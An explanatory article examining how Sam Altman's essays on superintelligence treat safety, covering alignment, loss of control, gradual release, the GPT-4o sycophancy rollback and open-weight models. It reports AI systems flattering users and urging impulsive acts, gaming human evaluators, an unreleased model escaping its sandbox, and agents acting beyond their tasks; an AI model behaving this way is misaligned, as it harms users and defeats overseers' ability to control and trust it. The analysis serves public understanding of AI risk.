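# Safety conditions in Sam Altman's essays on superintelligence, 2024–2025

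## The four essays and the terms they use

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between September 2024 and June 2025 he published four short essays on his personal websites about the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people: "The Intelligence Age", "Reflections", "Three Observations" and "The Gentle Singularity". In each, he promises great abundance and writes a few sentences about what has to go right beforehand or along the way. Those sentences carry some weight because Altman runs one of the few companies that could plausibly build such a system, and he was addressing the general public in his own name.

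OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, human-level AI), benefits all of humanity. In "Reflections", Altman (2025) recalls that the founders expected to do research and had no idea they would have to build a product company or raise so much capital. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which its staff had conceived as a demo. By January 2025 more than 300 million people were using it every week.

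### The essays in order

"The Intelligence Age" appeared on 23 September 2024 and runs to roughly 1,000 words. Altman published it at ia.samaltman.com, separate from his usual blog. A few days later, Grosser (2024) redacted a printout of the page for a piece also titled *The Intelligence Age*, and the date and address are still legible on it. In February 2025, the technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that the page looked like an official OpenAI post.

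Altman did not say why he published the essay when he did. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, suggested several possible reasons, including the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model and a funding round of more than $6 billion. The essay fits the funding round fairly well, since Altman argues that the world must build far more chips and energy supply to keep AI from becoming "mostly a tool for rich people". His main promise is "massive prosperity", with a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" eventually becoming commonplace. He also wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Morris (2024), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counted from the day of publication, that range runs from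 early 2030 to mid-2038.

"Reflections" is variously dated 5 and 6 January 2025. The blog's feed gives the time as 01:37 on 6 January in universal time, when it was still 5 January in California. The post is about 1,500 words long without its footnote. Altman opens with ChatGPT's second birthday, observes that "New years get people in a reflective mood", and at the end thanks the journalist Josh Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting this".

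About half of "Reflections" concerns the company and Altman's own dismissal. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, and he was back in charge within days. Altman calls the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". The promise comes only near the end, where he writes that OpenAI is now confident it knows how to build AGI and is beginning to aim past it, at superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else". The sentences on safety come just before that passage, in a paragraph that begins with the company's pride in its record. They are probably best read as part of a chief executive's account of his company as well as a view about the technology.

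Altman posted "Three Observations", an essay of about 1,200 words, on the same blog on 9 February 2025. OpenAI ran its first television commercial that day, during the Super Bowl. Siegler at first suspected that the post was meant to get ahead of the commercial, but found the two almost opposite in character.

The observations of the title are about economics:

- The intelligence of a model grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying those resources by the same factor.
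- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.
- The social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential".

The logarithm alone would discourage investors, because steady progress would require ever more money. But because of his claim about value, Altman sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop" in the near future. He also says that within a decade each person on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

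"The Gentle Singularity" followed on 10 June 2025, again on the blog. Writers about the future have long used "singularity" for a point beyond which machine-driven progress becomes too fast to foresee. Altman argues that people living through it will find it manageable, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

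Altman again did not say what prompted the essay. The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* puts its length at nearly 2,000 words and calls it a "strategically-timed counternarrative". That is a guess about motive, though the essay's reassuring tone makes it a reasonable one. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and summarises its central thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary goes too far, since Altman writes of "serious challenges" and his suggested path forward starts with an unsolved technical problem.

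### AGI and superintelligence

Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term". In "Three Observations" he describes it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that matched good professionals in law, programming and medicine but failed at much else might count as AGI on Altman's description and would not meet the glossary's definition.

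The definition of AGI also had commercial consequences in early 2025, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained its own definition of the term. Altman added a footnote to "Three Observations" saying that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions governing OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. TechSpot's report on "The Intelligence Age" attributes to OpenAI the view that such a system would be vastly smarter than humans. Altman does not define the word in any of the four essays, and he switches between it and "AGI". Siegler noticed that "AGI" never appears in "The Intelligence Age", where Altman writes of superintelligence. "Reflections" uses both terms, "Three Observations" uses only "AGI", and "The Gentle Singularity" uses "superintelligence" and mentions AGI once in passing. So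 a remark about safety in one essay may concern a system at human level, while a similar remark in another concerns a system well beyond it. The second is arguably much harder to make safe, since people would have to check work that they could not do themselves.

### The alignment problem and loss of control

The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Suppose a company trains a homework helper by rewarding it whenever a marker judges its answer correct. The company wants correct answers but is rewarding answers that look correct, so the helper can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

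Misalignment can also arise when the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from its training. In another experiment in the same report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Any definition of alignment has to settle whose wishes count, because those of the developer, the user, a particular community and society as a whole can conflict. Altman defines the problem only in "The Gentle Singularity", where he chooses the widest group and the longest view. He asks for a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", so a chatbot that reliably followed its user's instructions would not meet his standard.

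Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ over how complete the loss must be. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the safety engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that usually obeys a shutdown command but sometimes does not is a concern under the European wording, whereas the glossary's definition requires something closer to a permanent loss.

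A misaligned system could escape control only if it also had the ability to get around its overseers and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report highlights how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach and what it is permitted to do. A customer service chatbot with bad goals has few opportunities compared with an agent that can run code on a cloud computing platform.

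The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in any of the four essays. When Altman writes about control in "Three Observations", he means ordinary users having more control over the technology, or authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations.

### Conditions on building, releasing and distributing

A safety condition is a sentence stating that something about safety must be done for the promised future to go well. How much it requires of a developer depends on whether it applies to building, releasing or distributing the system. Under a condition on building, the developer may not create the system, or may not train it further, until the requirement is met. Under a condition on releasing, the developer may build the system but may not give users access until the requirement is met. A condition on distributing applies to a system that already works and governs how widely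 access spreads, who gets it and at what price.

Companies already write rules of the first two sorts. Several have published frameworks saying what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them in a table. In the version of Meta's framework listed there, the company will not release a model that it rates "High" for risk, and will stop developing one that it rates "Critical". Amazon's rule covers only release, and says that Amazon will not publicly deploy a model above its threshold without appropriate safeguards. OpenAI's framework includes a commitment to halt further development at its "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a specified standard.

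Well after the four essays, Altman put his name to a condition on building superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up people's power to decide their own future. The condition is plainly worded but loosely specified. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

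The difference between building and releasing a system matters because a laboratory can use it internally long before any customer sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI research and development among the sensitive settings in which companies may deploy AI. If a misaligned system with broad permissions were running a company's experiments, a rule about public release would offer no protection. Nor would a rule about distribution, which applies only once the system exists. One way to classify a sentence about safety is therefore to ask what the developer would have to stop doing if the requirement went unmet. Some sentences would not require the developer to stop anything in particular, so they express a hope or a duty without making any step depend on it.

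The table gives the sentence from each essay that comes closest to a safety condition. The sentence from "The Intelligence Age" appears near the end of the essay. In *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, a commentary on almost every paragraph of the essay, the lawyer Ralph Losey wrote that Altman "finally gives lip service to the problems" at that point.

| Essay | Nearest sentence to a safety condition | Step it concerns |
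|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | "we need to start working now to maximize AI's benefits while minimizing its harms" | None in particular |
| "Reflections" | A developer can best make AI safe by "iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world" | Releasing, as the route to safety |
| "Three Observations" | "there is a balance between safety and individual empowerment that will require trade-offs" | Distributing control to users |
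| "The Gentle Singularity" | "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally" | Distributing, which comes afterwards |

None of these sentences, at least on its face, sets a condition that must be met before a system is built. Their wording also varies, and only "The Gentle Singularity" uses the phrase "technically and societally". The closest Altman comes to it earlier is in "Reflections" and "Three Observations", where he explains that OpenAI releases its products early because society and the technology need time to "co-evolve".

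## "The Intelligence Age": risks admitted and outweighed by the upside

Altman's most direct remarks about risk in "The Intelligence Age" take up three sentences, about two thirds of the way through. They follow a paragraph in which he calls for more chips and energy. Immediately after them, he predicts a future "so bright that no one can do it justice".

### The risk passage

Altman begins by saying that we need to act "wisely but with conviction". The "but" contrasts the two qualities, presumably because wisdom might make a person hesitate. He does not say what action he means, but because the sentence comes straight after the paragraph on infrastructure, it most naturally means building AI and the chips and power supply it needs.

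Altman's strongest warning in the essay is that the coming age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges", but he doesn't say what the challenges are or what is at stake. Readers worried about unemployment and those worried about human extinction could both read this as acknowledging their concern.

In the third sentence he concedes that this "will not be an entirely positive story". Before the sentence is over, he adds that "the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves", and to the future, to work out how to navigate the risks. Laid out as an argument, the passage runs roughly as follows:

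1. Advanced AI brings serious risks, which Altman leaves unnamed.
2. Its benefits would be tremendous.
3. People today therefore have a duty, to themselves and to later generations, to find a way through the risks.

In context, the third step amounts to a duty to proceed with care. Taken literally, it is only a duty to deal with the risks, which a society could fulfil by waiting until it knew how. But the word "navigate" suggests dealing with them while moving forward, and Altman has already said he is confident that superintelligence will arrive.

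OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives a fuller version of the same reasoning. In it, the company wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing it "forever", so society and the developers have to "figure out how to get it right". Altman's 2024 essay omits the claim about stopping. The word "forever" leaves room for a temporary halt, and the 2023 document also refers to "massive risks".

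Whether a large benefit justifies going ahead depends heavily on the kind of risk. If the risk could destroy the benefit itself, the size of the benefit does not settle whether to build now or later, because a larger benefit also means a larger loss. Suppose the full benefit of superintelligence is worth 100 units. Building it now carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole benefit, while waiting ten years would lose 1% of the benefit but cut the chance of catastrophe to 2%. On average, building now is worth 95 units and waiting is worth about 97. If the benefit were ten times larger, the figures would be 950 and about 970, and waiting would still be better. These numbers are invented, and different numbers could favour building now.

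A temporary harm, such as a few hard years in the labour market, would leave most of the benefit intact, so a large enough upside could outweigh it. Altman's argument is therefore fairly good for this kind of risk but weak for others, and he does not say which kind he has in mind.

### Scarce computing power

Just before the risk passage, Altman warns that if the world builds too little infrastructure, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and will mostly serve the rich. He proposes making compute, the processing power that AI runs on, cheap and abundant. Because this danger comes from building too little, it gives a developer a reason to speed up.

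The essay also suits OpenAI's interests. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) described it as essentially a plea for more AI infrastructure. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* noted that the funding round then under way reportedly valued the company at roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to talk up the value of AI. That same week, according to the newsletter Transformer, he reportedly pitched the White House on building five-gigawatt data centres.

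Although this argument is self-interested, it has some support on access. Losey concedes that ChatGPT and its rivals have so far been free or affordable, and have not become tools for an elite. Cheap access to a chatbot would not change who owns the companies behind it, however, and he worries more about ownership, in a country where the richest tenth of households already held about two thirds of the wealth in mid-2024.

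The remedy looks weaker against war. Losey says that Altman does not mention geopolitical risks, although he has just quoted Altman's sentence about wars. He does offer a good example, suggesting that China could invade Taiwan for its chip factories, which no other country can match. Those factories would be more valuable to seize if they made more chips. Building factories in other countries might reduce the motive to invade, but Altman asks only for abundance and does not discuss where the chips would come from.

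### Jobs and the lamplighter

Altman returns to harm near the end of the essay, writing that AI will have downsides, as other technologies do, and that "we need to start working now" to increase the benefits and reduce the harms. This is more practical than anything in the risk passage because he calls for work to begin now, though he does not say who should do it. The comparison with other technologies also groups AI's harms with those that societies have absorbed before.

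His only detailed example is the labour market. He expects significant change, "good and bad", in the coming years, but says that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think and that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He argues that people have an innate desire to create and to be useful to one another, and that AI will amplify their abilities.

The essay closes with the example of a lamplighter, who lit street lamps by hand. Altman writes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He expects the prosperity of a hundred years from now to seem just as unimaginable to people today.

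The analogy compares a worker of the past with people living generations later and skips the years in between. A lamplighter who lost his job to electric lighting had to find other work in his own lifetime, and his great-grandchildren's prosperity did not help him. The analogy also assumes that new work will keep appearing for people to do, but superintelligence, unlike electric light, which replaced one task, could also do many of the new jobs it created.

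Altman partly anticipates this objection when he says that future activities may not look like "real jobs" to people today. This addresses the fear of having nothing to do but not of having no income, which he has since sounded less comfortable about. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported from an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that Altman thought AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital, and that nobody knew what to do about it. The two positions are compatible, since people can have plenty to do and still receive a shrinking share of what the economy produces.

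Losey agrees with Altman that work will not run out, but he calls the example a "straw man type argument" that lets Altman avoid harder subjects. He lists privacy, cyberattacks, deepfakes, biased data and excessive military reliance on AI, and suggests that discussing them would have ruined the tone of an "intentionally feel good article".

### "Qualified acknowledgment"

The most detailed study of how Altman handles risk in this essay is *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University. *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares the essay with "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 10,000 words that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Barkett reads both texts closely, first separately and then side by side, looking at word choice, the order of the argument and what each author leaves out. He asks how the leaders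 of private companies come to define what AGI will mean for everyone else.

One of the four techniques Barkett finds in both essays is "qualified acknowledgment", in which the writer admits a real problem, explains why people will overcome it, and leaves the optimistic forecast unchanged. Each risk becomes, in his phrase, "a speed bump rather than a stop sign". His main example from Altman is the labour paragraph. He argues that the lamplighter example makes present worries seem provincial, as though anyone concerned about jobs cannot see far enough ahead.

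Barkett also proposes a test for whether a caveat affects an essay's argument or is only for show, although he applies it to Amodei's opening remarks. A caveat passes if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces a real alternative, or still holds in the rest of the essay. Altman's admission that the story will not be entirely positive does badly on all three criteria. In the next paragraph he promises "massive prosperity" without reservation, and he never describes a future in which we fail to overcome the challenges.

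The comparison with Amodei is less convincing on this point. Barkett bases it on Amodei's list of five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world, the need for data and the laws of physics. Barkett accepts that the list is a serious analytical effort, but says it mainly makes the forecasts look carefully calculated. But these limits are reasons why benefits might arrive slowly, as when a slow clinical trial delays a cure. An AI system that people cannot control could itself do damage. Treating both delay and damage as "risk" makes the two essays look more alike than they are.

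Barkett also miscounts when he calls the risk passage Altman's "single concession to risk", since on a fair count Altman concedes something in three places. Altman writes plainly of downsides and harms a few paragraphs later, and Barkett himself discusses the labour example later in the paper. Barkett never discusses the other concession, the sentence about scarcity and war.

The correction weakens Barkett's argument only somewhat, because the labour paragraph follows his pattern closely. The scarcity sentence fits less well. There, Altman warns that things will go badly unless the world builds more, so the risk becomes an argument for his programme instead of something he reassures readers about. This is arguably more effective than playing the danger down, and Barkett's category does not cover it.

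Barkett acknowledges that close reading can show how an author builds a text but not whether readers believe it, and he has no evidence on readers. He concludes more broadly that the shared pattern comes partly from the position the two companies occupy, but he bases this on two essays and acknowledges that he has no comparable company that wrote differently. Without one, it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that people who write optimistic essays about technology tend to mention the problems briefly and move on.

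### Reactions in September 2024

Much of the early coverage was about the date. Morris led with the "few thousand days", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* reported that people discussing the essay on X had focused on the same phrase.

Journalists who discussed the risks disagreed about how much Altman had admitted. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* credited him with mentioning possible downsides, citing his warning about wars and the rich. Axios noted his labour example but complained that he "doesn't even bother to counter" the fear that superintelligent AI could turn against its creators and threaten civilisation. Transformer went further, saying the essay "doesn't even pay lip service" to concerns about AI's risks.

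Transformer's judgement is too harsh, since Altman does offer something like lip service. Axios makes a narrower complaint that holds up. Altman's essay never mentions that people might lose control of a superintelligent system, or that such a system might kill them. The omission is noticeable because he had been blunt about the danger before. As Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes, he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

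The essay's timing probably did not help. Three senior OpenAI executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, left the same week. Transformer also cited a Wall Street Journal report of unrest inside the company over rushed safety testing. California Governor Gavin Newsom had days left to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a disputed AI safety bill.

Other critics objected to the essay as a whole. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, published a marked-up copy and called it "a sales piece, not a work of science". SiliconANGLE, which reported the remark, replied that Altman did not seem to have claimed otherwise. McKay's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* reports that Ethan Mollick called the essay a victory lap and wondered whether it was premature. McKay was more sympathetic and preferred the word "conviction". These responses supply a little of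 the evidence on readers that Barkett lacks. They suggest that Altman's concessions did not satisfy people already following the subject, but they provide very little evidence of how the general public he was addressing reacted.

Altman has a reasonable defence. He was writing a short essay for a general audience, which left no room to argue through every danger of AI. He does tell readers that the stakes are extremely high, and his views on extinction were available elsewhere. An author may reasonably divide a subject between several pieces of writing. Amodei does something partly similar in his essay, where he explains that he had previously concentrated on risks because he thought he could do more good that way, and then writes mostly about benefits.

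That defence justifies the lack of detail better than the choice of example. Altman had room to develop one harm, and he chose a worry about jobs that he says he does not share, adding an example about lamplighters. He could have mentioned losing control in a single clause. Without that, readers unfamiliar with his earlier statements could not tell that "extremely high-stakes" might include it.

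## "Reflections" and "Three Observations": safety through gradual release, and safety weighed against user freedom

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that people had to find a way through the risks of AI, but he did not say how. A little over three months later, in "Reflections", he wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it "iteratively and gradually", so that society can adapt and the developer can learn from experience. OpenAI usually calls this policy iterative deployment. "Three Observations" added that safety and user freedom sometimes conflict.

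### How early release could make AI safer

Altman states the argument for gradual release in one sentence and adds another about using feedback from real applications to guide safety research. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. The developer releases a system early, before it is very powerful.
2. People and institutions get used to it and adjust their habits and rules.
3. Everyday use reveals faults that the developer missed.
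4. The developer fixes them.
5. The next, more capable system is safer as a result.

Five weeks later, in "Three Observations", Altman repeated only the second step, writing that OpenAI launches products early and often partly to give people and AI time to "co-evolve". This claim is more modest because it concerns public adjustment and allows for other motives, which are presumably commercial, since OpenAI has products to sell.

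OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a fuller version of the argument for gradual release in March 2025. The company explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is steady, today's system is the best available guide to tomorrow's, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Gradual release works only if faults are visible in ordinary use. The harm must also be small or reversible, because faults are fixed only after they cause damage. People need enough time between releases to notice and respond to problems, and the lessons must still apply to the next system. A chatbot that gets dates wrong meets all these conditions. A system that behaves well whenever people check its work fails the first, and a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus fails the second.

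OpenAI recognises some of these limits. In the March document, it said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. Altman doesn't mention such exceptions in "Reflections", although he says OpenAI should lead in alignment research. Altman (2026) was more careful in *Our principles*, published that April, where he wrote that gradual release was not OpenAI's "only safety strategy" and that the company also needed to make safe systems.

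"Gradual" can also mean two things. A developer can make each model only slightly more capable than the last, or it can release one model to more users over time. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-5.6 in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners, at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July. Widening access in stages limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it does little to help society adjust, because most people cannot yet use the system.

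### Six months of adjustment

Altman later described a world with very little time between releases. In "The Gentle Singularity", he imagines AI helping researchers do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. Doing it in a month would mean working at 120 times the old pace.

Suppose schools need six months to rewrite their exam rules after a new model comes out. If laboratories could do a decade of research at the old pace in a month, they would do 60 years of it in that time, and the new rules would be decades out of date. If a decade of research took them a year, they would still do five years of it in those six months. That is longer than the time between February 2019, when OpenAI announced its early language model GPT-2, and the release of ChatGPT.

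A company could speed up its research without releasing models more often. But if it kept releasing a model every six months, each one would be 60 years of research ahead of the last, and lessons from the old model might be of little use. If it kept the steps as small as they are now, it would have to release a new model about every day and a half. It could keep both small steps and long gaps only by slowing the research itself, which Altman doesn't propose in either essay.

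Even without such an acceleration, small steps are hard to guarantee. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that gradual release works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from its earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 were each plausibly a jump already. He worried most about a future jump that makes existing safety methods fail just as the failures become more dangerous.

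By April 2026 Altman was writing that co-evolution "requires time", and OpenAI soon slowed down twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. So a developer can slow down when it wants to. However, the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was keeping it. OpenAI could not have learned of that fault in time through public release, because the model escaped before any customer had used it.

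### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, put Altman's argument to a more ordinary test less than four months after "Reflections". OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

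Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Much of this fits Altman's five steps. A fault showed up in use within days, and OpenAI removed it quickly and then changed its procedures. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also learned how many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier and could hardly have discovered in a laboratory test.

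But before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process had no specific test for it, and the company's other measurements looked good. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

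The small trial was a small-scale gradual release, and it pushed OpenAI toward the wrong decision. People often like to hear that they are right, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the model was flattering them. A developer can learn from use only if users' reactions are evidence of what it needs to know. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

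OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed, on a service with 500 million weekly users. One lesson it drew was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, which is a difficulty for a policy built on small steps. The fault was also fairly easy to notice. If the model had flattered people a little less, or only on rare subjects, it might have gone on doing so for months.

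### Brundage's objection and the tenth anniversary

A month and a half before the rollback, OpenAI had argued with a former employee about where its release policy came from. In 2019 the company at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. In the March 2025 document, it attributed this decision to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, which had led it to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

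Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. Nolan reported that Brundage praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each one, which Brundage called "100% consistent" with its current policy. He said none of that depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

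Brundage's concern was the burden of proof, so the dispute matters more than GPT-2's abilities might suggest. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs and often drifted into gibberish. Brundage saw holding a model back until the developer knows more about it as part of gradual release. OpenAI's account was that it had been too cautious, and he feared the lesson would be to "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

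Brundage has the better case on the history, since OpenAI did release a partial version of GPT-2 before the full one. Nobody knew beforehand that the model would turn out to be harmless, so its harmlessness does not make the wait a mistake. Mowshowitz makes the same point, arguing that releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI test whether the model was dangerous while the company could still turn it off. He supports gradual release for current models, but only if developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop".

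Brundage's reading of OpenAI's intentions is less certain, because elsewhere in the same document the company says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Altman has since moved some way towards Brundage's position. In April 2026 he still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to discover gradual release. He also promised to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax limits as evidence came in, which is roughly the burden of proof that Brundage wanted.

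Altman gave his most confident verdict on the policy between those two statements. On 11 December 2025, a decade after OpenAI was announced, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that gradual release had been controversial at first but was "one of our best decisions ever" and had become the industry standard. He said it let people "form intuitions" about AI and let society and the technology co-evolve. He did not repeat the claim from "Reflections" that it was the best way to make a system safe, or give an example of a fault that release had uncovered, although the GPT-4o rollback less than eight months earlier would have been a reasonable example.

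If gradual release really is the industry standard, OpenAI no longer decides how much time society gets to adapt. A six-month gap between its own models gives little rest if several competitors release theirs in the meantime. OpenAI's launches may also have shortened the time between releases across the industry. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in interest and spending on AI. Gradual release can therefore reduce the time between models that it depends on.

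### Safety weighed against empowerment

"Individual empowerment" is Altman's term for giving ordinary users more access to AI and control over it. In "Three Observations", he writes that many people at OpenAI expect to give users more control than before, "including open-sourcing more", and accept that this involves trade-offs with safety. He says that OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that some limits related to AGI safety will probably be unpopular, but he wants to lean towards empowerment as AGI gets closer. He says the "other likely path" is that authoritarian governments use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance.

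"Three Observations" seems to conflict with "Reflections". In January, giving people access to AI was the way to make it safe, but in February, giving them more control reduced safety. Both positions can be right if they concern different products. OpenAI can watch how people use a chatbot that runs on its own computers, and can withdraw it, but it loses much of that ability when it hands over the model itself. Even so, Altman concludes in both essays that OpenAI should release more, and he doesn't say in either what evidence would persuade him to release less.

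Safety and user freedom conflict in some cases. A model that will answer any question about viruses gives a legitimate biologist more freedom but also helps a terrorist. In other cases there is little conflict. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic made it safer and arguably served its users better, and OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by offering people more control over the chatbot's personality. The trade-off applies least to loss of control over an AI system. Users would lose their power along with everyone else, so preventing that outcome protects their freedom.

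Altman had used the image of two paths before. In a Washington Post article of July 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), he contrasted AI led by the United States and its allies with authoritarian AI and wrote, "There is no third option". "Three Observations" is a little more cautious, calling surveillance only the other *likely* path. By April 2026 he had described at least a third possible future, with a different danger. He wrote in "Our principles" that power would be held either by "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence or by people in a decentralised way.

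A democracy could also restrict a few very dangerous abilities and leave most uses of AI free, much as many countries control explosives but not chemistry lessons. It is unclear how far empowering users would prevent surveillance, because an authoritarian government can decide which AI services its citizens may use and can itself download openly released models.

### The case for leaning towards users

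Altman's case is stronger as an argument about power in general than as one about authoritarian states. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was stating his own views, makes the general argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers and police enforced their orders and workers produced the wealth they taxed. If machines can do the enforcing and data centres can supply the revenue, a government may no longer need the public's consent. People could then lose most of their influence even if they kept their right to vote.

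On this view, a safety policy that keeps powerful AI in the hands of a government or a few companies is also seriously risky. Boaz Barak, one of three people Altman thanked for reviewing drafts of "Three Observations", makes a related argument in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Barak works on AI safety and considers the risks real, but he points out that governments have often used threats to justify taking away freedoms, including real threats such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period. He says that trying to achieve perfect safety would fail and would also take away people's liberty.

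This is a good reason to count concentrated power among the dangers of AI, but it does not establish how much access people should have. Ball rejects the most radical decentralisation and says that a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would have struck the wrong balance. He also warns that decentralisation would not solve every problem, citing an incident in which AI agents acted beyond their assigned tasks. Altman made a similar concession in April 2026, when he wrote that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", the opposite of the direction he favoured in "Three Observations".

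### Open models and gpt-oss

The remark about open-sourcing was the most concrete part of the trade-off, and OpenAI acted on it within six months. About a week before he posted "Three Observations", Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, according to a copy of his answer published by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately and alter it.

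Releasing a model's weights gives users a great deal of control but takes away the developer's power to undo a mistake. In July 2025, Altman delayed OpenAI's planned open model for more safety tests, writing in a post quoted by Gizmodo, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI could not have rolled back such a model as it did GPT-4o. For that reason, Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly be much bolder with models that it keeps on its own computers.

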